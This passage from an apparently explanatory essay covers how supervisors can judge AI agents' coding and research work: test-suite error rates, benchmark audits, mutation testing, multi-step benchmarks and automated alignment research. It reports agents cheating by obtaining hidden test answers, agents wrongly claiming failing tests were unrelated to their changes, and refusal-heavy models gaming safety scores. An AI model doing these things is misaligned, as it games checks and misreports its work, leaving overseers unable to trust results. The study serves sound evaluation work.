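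Version 1.4.0, the first official release in Rust, came out on 20 August, although Anthropic's Claude Code had been using the port since June. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list 202 fixed issues and label at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. In one, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less ended too early. In another, a download could lose its last part. The notes don't identify which regressions came from the port. *Bun 1.4* by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announces many new features in 1.4.0, so some regressions may have other causes.

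Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project and has fallen out with Sumner, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code. He is right that passing the suite can't show that the port is free of bugs, since the old version passed the same tests despite its memory faults. Passing shows that the port behaves as the tests require. Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed, which is fair only if one discounts the agents' reviews and Sumner's own reading of much of the code.

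Prisma, a company that runs the port in production, found that the port behaved better than the earlier stable release under the conditions that mattered to its service. The company added that the unsafe code still had to be audited and the translated code reviewed.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter names three conditions for repeating such a project: a motivated engineer who knows the code base very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Most new features can't meet the second condition because nobody has written tests for them yet. If agents write those tests along with the feature, the tests can reflect the agents' misunderstanding of what the feature should do.

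## Find out what a passing test is worth

Even tests written by people can mislead a supervisor. Wrong solutions pass if a test suite (a set of tests run together) covers too few cases, and correct solutions fail if it checks for something the task didn't require. An agent can also exploit the tests to pass without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers.

### From a pass to a probability

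How likely a passing change is to be correct depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of submitted changes that are correct. Let f be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong changes that pass, and r the false-reject rate, the share of correct changes that fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(correct | pass) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

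The top line is the share of all changes that are correct and pass. The bottom line is the share that pass at all.

In the invented example from the previous section, agents submitted 1,000 changes, of which 200 were defective. The automated tests missed 40% of the defects, so f = 0.4. If they also rejected 5% of the correct changes, r = 0.05.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 760 | 40 | 800 |
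| Defective | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 changes that pass, 760 (90.5%) are correct. Since 80% of all the changes are correct, a pass raises the probability that a change is correct by only about ten percentage points. A quarter of the failing changes are also correct, so a failure doesn't prove that a change is wrong.

Suppose the team gives its agents harder work, and only half of their changes are correct. With the same tests, 475 correct and 200 defective changes pass out of 1,000, so only 70.4% of passing changes are correct. To get back to 90.5%, the team would have to cut the false-accept rate from 40% to 10%.

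In practice nobody hands the supervisor p, f and r. Several recent studies have tried to measure how often real test suites go wrong.

### Suites that accept wrong work

Programming-contest sites accept a submitted program if it passes all of their hidden tests. Researchers often treat these verdicts as correct when they train or score models. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) reports an audit of 20,375 accepted programs from one such site, AtCoder. The audit showed that 589 of them, or 2.9%, were wrong.

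For each of 106 problems, researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent the problem statement and one accepted solution, and had it write up to 50 test inputs. The agent saw neither the official tests nor the accepted programs being audited. The researchers then ran those programs on the agent's inputs and looked for outputs that differed from the expected ones.

If a program's output differs from the expected output, the program isn't necessarily wrong, because the expected output or the input may be at fault. Xie and colleagues therefore used the output that eight accepted human solutions agreed on as the expected output. To confirm that the problem statement allowed each input, they ran a separate program that a model had written from the statement alone. They settled disputes with brute-force programs, which try every possibility and so are slow but simple.

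Codex's tests initially flagged 746 programs. The researchers removed 10 that also failed the official tests because they ran too slowly, seven whose failures they couldn't reproduce, and 15 that differed only through rounding. They also withdrew 125 flags because most programs in a larger pool of accepted ones disagreed with the eight solutions. Of these flags, 123 came from a single problem, so one bad expected output can wrongly reject many programs. As a last check on the remaining 589 flags, a model wrote new solutions without seeing the expected outputs, and none of these solutions contradicted a flag.

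Four other agents did the same job, and together the five exposed 906 wrong programs. Without the check on inputs, the count would have more than doubled, because another 1,094 programs failed only on inputs that the problem statement forbids.

The 2.9% is a lower bound, because better tests might expose more faults. The researchers took only the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, about 9% of those available, and didn't count slowness as a fault, so the figure isn't a rate for the whole site. People wrote the programs, so it may not hold for agents' work. It is also the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is different from f, the share of wrong programs that get accepted. The official suites caught 1,136 wrong programs that Codex's tests missed, so the audit doesn't show that agents write better tests than the site does.

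Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined agents' own work and found a much higher share of wrong passes. They collected 11,041 passing patches (code changes) from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human engineers had screened for quality. Their strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

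In one task, the agents had to change how a program passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text. A correct patch converts other values, such as numbers, to text, but 25 patches left out the conversion and still passed.

These counts also give a rough estimate of the false-accept rate, f. If all 30 agents attempted all 500 tasks, they made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all those failures and all the newly rejected patches were really wrong, then 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches had passed the original tests. That makes f about 36%, even though only a fifth of the passing patches were wrong.

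The strengthened tests may themselves reject correct work. Yu and colleagues inspected them and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests before counting rejections. Excluding all 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or about 15% of the passing patches. They describe the 53 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of tasks. The share of correct patches that the new tests reject is still unknown.

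Code can also pass all its tests and still be unfit to merge. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 pull requests that AI models had written for three SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model wrote each one. They would have declined to merge roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

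That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones. Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Whether a badly written but working change counts as a false accept depends on what the supervisor wants to learn from the test.

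The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their code. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

### Suites that reject correct work

OpenAI has audited two versions of SWE-bench and found many tests that fail correct solutions. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked any they flagged. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

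In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so an agent that solved the problem but gave its function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests checked fixes for three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

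The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI chose to audit because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with faulty tests are likely to end up in such a group. The 82 flawed problems the audit found make up 16.4% of all 500, and the overall rate would be higher if any of the other 362 were flawed. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated the rate at between 5% and 10%. METR's maintainers also looked at a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task, though METR hadn't chosen the patches at random.

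OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, because they compete on the benchmark. But it published examples from public code that others can check, and some of its evidence casts doubt on its own model's successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting named "edit_only" that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning text showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. An over-strict test can therefore favour a model that has seen the answer in training over one that solves the problem as described.

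OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any flaws in those.

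Some of the broken tasks had the opposite flaw, with tests that checked so little that incomplete work could pass. The agent-assisted review found this flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%.

OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen to 80.3%, which is 587 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Thin tests may explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others. A supervisor who sees only the total score can't tell these passes from honest solutions.

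### Passes that come from exploiting the test

An agent can pass even a thorough and fair test without doing the work. Suppose the agent exploits the tests on 50 of the 200 defective changes in the example. Those 50 pass, along with 40% of the other 150, so 110 defective changes get through instead of 80. The team could add enough test cases to catch the 60 ordinary faults, but the 50 exploited changes would still pass.

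METR encountered this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

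METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR's usual method is to fit a curve of success against task length and find where it crosses 50%. The result depended heavily on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

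| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved these tasks honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | — | Cheating shows the same ability as solving the task |

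Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The estimate of more than 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and METR calls none of the three figures robust. Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because METR would have counted any undetected cheating as success. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

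METR adds that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation also wasn't fully independent, since OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any conclusions.

One way to detect cheating is to set tasks that nobody can pass honestly. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification must fail, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut. This shows whether an agent will cheat when it would otherwise fail, but it may cheat at a different rate on ordinary tasks that it can solve.

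### Plant faults to measure a suite

A team can also test its own tests with mutation testing, in which a program makes copies of the code, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. The changed copies are called mutants. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails; a mutant that survives may point to a gap in the tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the proportion of mutants killed.

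Suppose that the data loader from the training script has one test, which reads 1,024 examples in batches of 32 and checks that each comes out exactly once. The engineer plants five changes:

| Planted change | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the first example | Killed | One example is missing |
| Deliver the last batch twice | Killed | 32 examples come out twice |
| Drop an incomplete last batch | Survives | 1,024 examples fill the batches exactly |
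| Attach each label to the wrong example | Survives | The test ignores labels |
| Fetch two batches ahead instead of one | Survives | The output is the same |

The mutation score is 2/5, or 40%. The last change doesn't affect the output, so no test of the output could catch it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and leaving it out raises the score to 2/4, or 50%. The other two survivors reveal gaps in the tests. If the engineer also runs the test with 1,000 examples and compares the labels, the suite will kill all four non-equivalent mutants.

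A score of 50% means a false-accept rate of 50% only if the planted faults resemble the ones agents really make. Simple rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, don't produce the full variety of real faults. Language models can plant more realistic ones. Yu and colleagues used them to generate plausible but wrong patches and find gaps in SWE-bench's tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) points out that mutants also aren't independent of one another. If a single test kills 30 similar mutants, the score rises much more than the suite's ability to find other faults.

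Mutation testing also assumes that the original code is correct. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, studied more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models had written for Java code with known bugs. When the models worked from correct code, the mutation score helped show which model's tests would catch real bugs introduced later. But the method doesn't apply if the code may already be faulty, because every test must pass on the original code, and the tester would have to leave out any test that failed by exposing an existing bug.

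The limitation matters when an agent has just written the code. If the agent's loader wrongly drops incomplete batches and its tests require that behaviour, the tests could kill every mutant and still pass on the faulty loader. A high mutation score would then show only that the tests are good at detecting changes to the current behaviour.

To compare an agent's own tests with those of a separate verifier, Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct code for three services that store data between requests. The agent's tests missed subtle interactions between operations. A verifier that didn't see the coding agent's conversation caught more of the faults (p = 0.006), though it occasionally wrote a test with a wrong expected result. Using a verifier model from another provider brought no further gain. This is some evidence against relying on a mix of providers, but three services are too few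 to settle the question.

### What hidden tests add

Sion and April use the evaluation gap to measure how far agents have fitted their work to the visible tests. The gap is the share of programs that pass those tests minus the share that pass hidden tests of the same specification. If 92% pass the visible tests and 80% pass the hidden ones, the gap is 12 percentage points. They cite research on another benchmark, SpecBench, in which the gap grew with the amount of code.

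Xie and colleagues report on programs that language models wrote for 41 recent contest problems. Of 596 programs that passed all the public sample tests, at least 63 gave wrong results on further inputs.

Hidden tests can still accept wrong work, as those on AtCoder and in SWE-bench both did. Hiding tests can also cause false rejects, because an agent can't learn about a requirement that appears only in the tests, so the specification should state every name and behaviour that the hidden tests depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that a supervisor can't assume the tests are hidden. The tests and expected answers need to be on a machine that the agent can't reach, including through the code it submits.

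When a hidden test fails, Sion and April recommend giving the agent an input that reproduces the failure, but not the test itself or a suggested fix. The agent can then repair the fault without seeing the rest of the suite.

Before relying on a hidden test suite, a team can run it on programs already known to be correct or faulty. The team can plant faults in a program to check whether the suite accepts wrong work. To check whether the suite rejects correct work, the team needs several correct solutions that differ from one another. A correct solution that used a different name for "get_annotation" would have exposed the flaw in that task before any model was scored on it.

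## Check between the steps of a long job

Even with a trustworthy test of one change, the engineer can't predict how a long series of changes will end. Suppose she gives her agent twenty changes to make to the training code, and it gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

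Real steps aren't independent, because later work uses earlier work. If the first change makes the data loader attach labels to the wrong examples, the next nineteen changes may all depend on a model trained on mislabeled data. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 show that agents usually build on their mistakes without noticing them, although an agent could also find one and fix it.

### Twenty requests in a row

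In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) describe BOBA-Bench, which they built at Amazon from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, and each chain retraces changes made by a project's developers. Language models wrote the requests from the tests the developers had added, without seeing the developers' code.

The agent gets the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and starts from the code it had after the previous request. After every submission, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and it gets the next request whether or not the tests pass. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

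On average, 51% of attempts ended with code that passed every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39%. These figures depend only on the final code, so an agent gets full credit if it breaks something and repairs it later. Fewer than two in five attempts got through all twenty requests without missing one or breaking earlier work.

The simple arithmetic predicts that stricter figure well. Claude Opus 5.5 made its first mistake at a rate of about 2.8% per request, which implies that 57% of chains would have no mistakes. In its first attempts, 56% of chains had none.

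Faulty tests probably caused some of the recorded failures. A judge model reran doubtful cases and classified 795 of 4,787 failures as test errors, so the scores may somewhat understate how well the agents did.

### Why the success rates for single requests differ

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 66% to 84% of requests in chains, depending on the model. Agents handled the single requests on the developers' code, where all the earlier work was sound, but in chains they worked on their own code, including its mistakes.

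The grading rules lower the second figure further. If a test for request 5 fails, it also counts against request 6 and every later request until the agent fixes the fault. About 27% of all requests in chains failed, but two-thirds of those failures came only from earlier mistakes. Agents made new mistakes in 6.6% of requests when all earlier tests passed, close to the 5% the first figure implies, and in 15.8% when something was already broken.

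Agents might also do worse in chains because their code is harder to extend than a person's, even when it works. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave each agent the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one by the agent itself, which had retried each earlier request until it passed the hidden tests. Agents succeeded only about one percentage point less often on their own verified code, and the largest gap for any model was 3.6 points. The comparison includes only the stages an agent could reach with all its earlier work passing, so it may favour easier projects.

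### The effect of one unnoticed mistake

Cuadron and Gupta also let five models continue after a silent miss and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The next request failed 18 points more often than after verified work. Part of that difference arises because hard requests tend to come together. For three models, the researchers therefore tried the same later requests on the developers' code as well:

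| Model | Next request fails after verified work | Next request fails after a silent miss | Same requests as after the miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison. They differ by 9 to 19 points, although for Claude Fable 5 the difference could be due to chance. Most mistakes also lasted, since only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. Those that did usually passed within one or two requests.

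In 44% of cases, an agent's first mistake broke something that had worked before. For example, GPT-5.6 was extending cleo, a library for command-line programs. For request 8, it correctly added three decorators, labels that a programmer places above a function, each of which registered the function as a command. For request 9, it had to let programmers combine them. Working in a new conversation, the agent saw that the latest commit had only just added the decorators and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered a command when used alone. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed from then until the end of the chain.

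In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. Their benchmark has 73 software features in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, and agents build each one in two to ten stages. An agent stays in the same conversation for all the stages but doesn't see the hidden-test results. Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features passed the final tests.

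Agents met a stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage and 22.6% of the time after failing it. Among agents on the same stage of the same task, the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%. Weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage, which could explain part of this difference, but the overall gap also appeared within each agent's own results.

In FeatureArc, only 3.3% of the runs whose new features passed the final tests had damaged the project's existing behaviour. Keeping the conversation history may have helped agents remember what to preserve, but neither study tested this directly.

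### What the agents' own checks contributed

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. A passing result told a supervisor almost nothing:

| Work | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the hidden tests, if the agent's own tests had passed |
|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench, all requests | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| FeatureArc, all stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| FeatureArc, stages after a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

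The BOBA-Bench row counts only new failures, and the FeatureArc rows cover only the tests of new behaviour.

Despite these figures, an agent's own tests may still be useful. The agent may use them to find and fix many faults before it submits, and neither study measured how much worse the code would have been without them. But the faults that remain at submission are mostly ones the tests miss, because the tests have already found most of those they can.

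Many of those faults occur because the agent builds the same misunderstanding into both the code and its tests. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent started from sound work, tested every stated requirement and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden tests. In just over half of those stages, the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification.

Agents also tended to explain away failures. In 321 of 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or older than them. It had run the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 of those 321 stages. A supervisor can require that comparison whenever an agent makes this claim.

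Agents didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. When they noticed it, they repaired it in 34 of 50 stages. The researchers had language models label the agents' behaviour, and a human reviewer who hadn't seen the labels agreed with them on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

A second agent's review was little better. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and let it run its own tests. The models judged correctly 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. If 91.4% of submissions are correct, then by Bayes' rule a submission it accepts has about a 93% chance of being correct. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong implementations but rejected 58% of the correct ones.

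The three OpenAI models were more lenient with their own code than with other models' code. Using a reviewer from another provider wouldn't have solved the problem, because the OpenAI models also rejected more of the other models' correct work.

The wrong implementations in this experiment were hard to spot because most had already passed their author's own tests. The agents that reviewed Bun's port to Rust found real faults, but they could compare the new code with a working original. Special training may also help. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a small, inexpensive model can learn to find the first mistake in a long run, and that agents in three fields did better with its help.

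### What an outside verdict changed

Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains with one addition. Whenever one of the first nineteen requests left a hidden test failing, they told the agent that verification had failed, without naming the test, and gave it one chance to repair the work before moving on.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test at some point by 3 to 9 points, though the increase was statistically clear for only four models. Each repair started in a fresh conversation, so the agent had to work out what it had built before it could fix it.

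Because the verdict came from the hidden tests, it was always correct by the benchmark's standard. A person trying out the software would miss some faults, so an ordinary check would probably gain less than eight points.

In separate runs that kept the same conversation going, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its misses after the bare message and 46% when the message named the failing tests. It took about four rounds of the bare message to match that second rate. After a successful repair, the model failed the next request about as rarely as it did on verified code. Successful repairs may have been more common on easier work, so the repair may not fully explain the low failure rate.

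False rejects did little harm as long as they were rare and the agent kept its conversation. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but rejecting every second one removed most of the benefit of checking. False rejects did more harm when each repair began in a fresh conversation. In the runs with one correct submission in ten rejected, 3.5% to 11.4% of these needless repairs broke working code, depending on the model, compared with an average of less than 2% when the conversation continued.

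### Where to place the checks

The arithmetic of independent steps gives a rough idea of how often to check. Suppose again that the agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps, and that each check finds every mistake and the agent repairs it before continuing. The table gives the average number of steps, out of twenty, that the agent would carry out after a mistake nobody had caught:

| When the supervisor checks | Number of checks | Steps built on a mistake |
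|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1 | 7.2 |
| Every ten steps | 2 | 3.9 |
| Every five steps | 4 | 1.9 |
| After every step | 20 | 0 |

If every check takes the same time and money, the first few save the most work. Automatic checks are fast and cheap enough to run after every step. In BOBA-Bench, a typical check took 16 or 17 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent in computing, not counting the work of writing the tests. People can't examine every step, so they have to choose which ones to check.

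Supervisors should start by checking the steps that most later work depends on. In both benchmarks, a new mistake was about as likely at an early step as at a later one, as long as all the earlier work was sound, but an early mistake can damage more of what follows. For the training code, the engineer should check the data loader and the program that calculates the loss before the agent starts tuning anything that uses them.

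Each check should also cover earlier work. In 38.5% of first failures in BOBA-Bench, the new request's tests all passed and only older behaviour broke. In FeatureArc, a quarter of the runs that passed the last stage's tests failed the tests of the whole feature. The full set of tests should run again after every repair, because repairs can break things too.

When a check fails, the engineer should tell the agent what went wrong. If she has only a vague suspicion, she should confirm it first, since a needless repair can damage working code.

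### From Python projects to research

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of its projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of a project's first chain. Not every request depends on the one before. The longest run of requests that each used code from an earlier one was typically about six, so a job with twenty tightly linked steps could go worse. FeatureArc, which has larger changes and three more languages, found results in the same direction.

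Neither benchmark tested research, where an agent also builds on earlier steps as it prepares data, trains a model, analyses the results and chooses the next experiment. But research often has no hidden test of whether a conclusion is right, and chance variation can conceal a fault. Some faults even make results look better. If examples from the test data leak into the training data, the score rises, and the agent has little reason to look for a mistake.

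Errors spread less in other research work. Twenty experiments that start from the same verified code don't depend on one another, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the other nineteen. The benchmarks' percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to research, but the advice to verify shared foundations first still makes sense.

Suppose the engineer plans twenty such experiments with six ten-minute runs each, or 20 hours of computing. If the shared loader mixes up the labels and she finds out at the end, she has to repeat all twenty experiments. She could compare a sample of labels with the source data before the first run, and confirm that the unchanged script still reaches its known loss.

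## Use scores to guide research without mistaking them for the goal

Once the engineer has checked the shared labels and reproduced the known loss, she can let the agent start its twenty experiments. The agent will use the score from each one to decide what to try next, because it would spend most of its time waiting if she studied every result first. She therefore needs to know how far she can rely on the scores.

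### The case for frequent scores

Scoring each experiment as it finishes exposes many mistakes while they are still easy to fix. It also lets an agent drop a poor idea after an hour of computing instead of a week.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which parts of alignment research people could safely hand over to AI. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The easiest parts to evaluate have a precise measure, such as how often a model flatters its users. Most experimental science has no single number like that, but researchers can check its ideas against existing data and test them with new experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work. He thinks neuroscience and economics are harder to evaluate because neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain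 and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

He is therefore reasonably optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. Companies also want agents to do biology, product design and AI development, so they have a commercial reason to learn how to evaluate agents' work.

Carlsmith also sees limits to this optimism. When an agent games the score in ordinary AI development, a training run fails and the team tries again, but the team may not get a second chance if the agent games the evidence that a dangerous system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they describe research that looks compelling but contains critical errors that nobody detects, which leaves a developer wrongly confident that its system is safe. They expect such errors mainly in work that is hard to supervise. Some of that work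 has no usable score, and even a good score can mislead.

### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts to fix them

The strongest evidence for using frequent scores comes from an Anthropic project, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The project covered ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

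For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score before trying again.

The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed:

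share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the gap to 1.00. To combine k benchmarks, the researchers took the geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product of the shares closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't score well while neglecting one benchmark.

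The researchers also guarded against shortcuts. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions. Before any training, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

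The agents raised the score for all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all audits with Petri. In this tool, one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst thing the tested model did.

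Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety research, who proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their methods, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of feedback than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 further runs.

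The evidence that the methods preserved general ability is weaker. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check because, with only 200 to 300 questions per test, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but can't confirm that ability is unchanged.

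In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, had closed 72%. This time the agent was trying to improve the Petri audit score, so the audit could no longer serve as an independent test.

Anthropic sells the model that did this research, so it has an interest in the result, but it has published the code for others to try. Anthropic gave the study a bolder title on its blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title fits the evidence better, because agents can work this way only on failures that people already know how to measure.

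### More readings don't correct a wrong target

Suppose a team uses a benchmark to estimate how safely a model behaves, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each reading differs from the true value by a fixed error b, the bias, and a random error with standard deviation σ. When the team averages n independent readings, the random errors partly cancel out, but the bias is the same in all of them. The average squared error is then:

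mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

If the benchmark reads 4 points too high on average and the noise is 3 points, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is √(16 + 9) = 5 points after one reading, 4.11 after averaging ten, and 4.01 after averaging a hundred. More frequent feedback reduces the noise but not the 4-point bias, so the team becomes more certain of a score that is still too high.

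If a team only wants to know which method is better, a bias that is the same for every method does no harm, because it cancels out in the comparison. The comparison can mislead when some methods raise the score more than they improve the model, and an agent that searches for high scores will tend to find those methods.

For example, a model that refuses nearly every request rarely does anything harmful, but it isn't much use. Chen and colleagues expected agents to exploit this, so in a week-long run with twelve agents and a larger model, they rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 out of 100 but failed this check, as did 69 of the 73 versions rejected in that run. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the refusal check, the team would have chosen a model that looked more than twice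 as safe partly because it was less helpful.

Agents can also fit their methods to one benchmark. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The team received scores from a single benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Chen and colleagues then had three teams of agents work on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and found almost no average improvement on benchmarks the teams hadn't worked on.

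Using several benchmarks helped, but a higher score still didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods that had improved the score for two of the failures, and audited a few from different parts of each ranking. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
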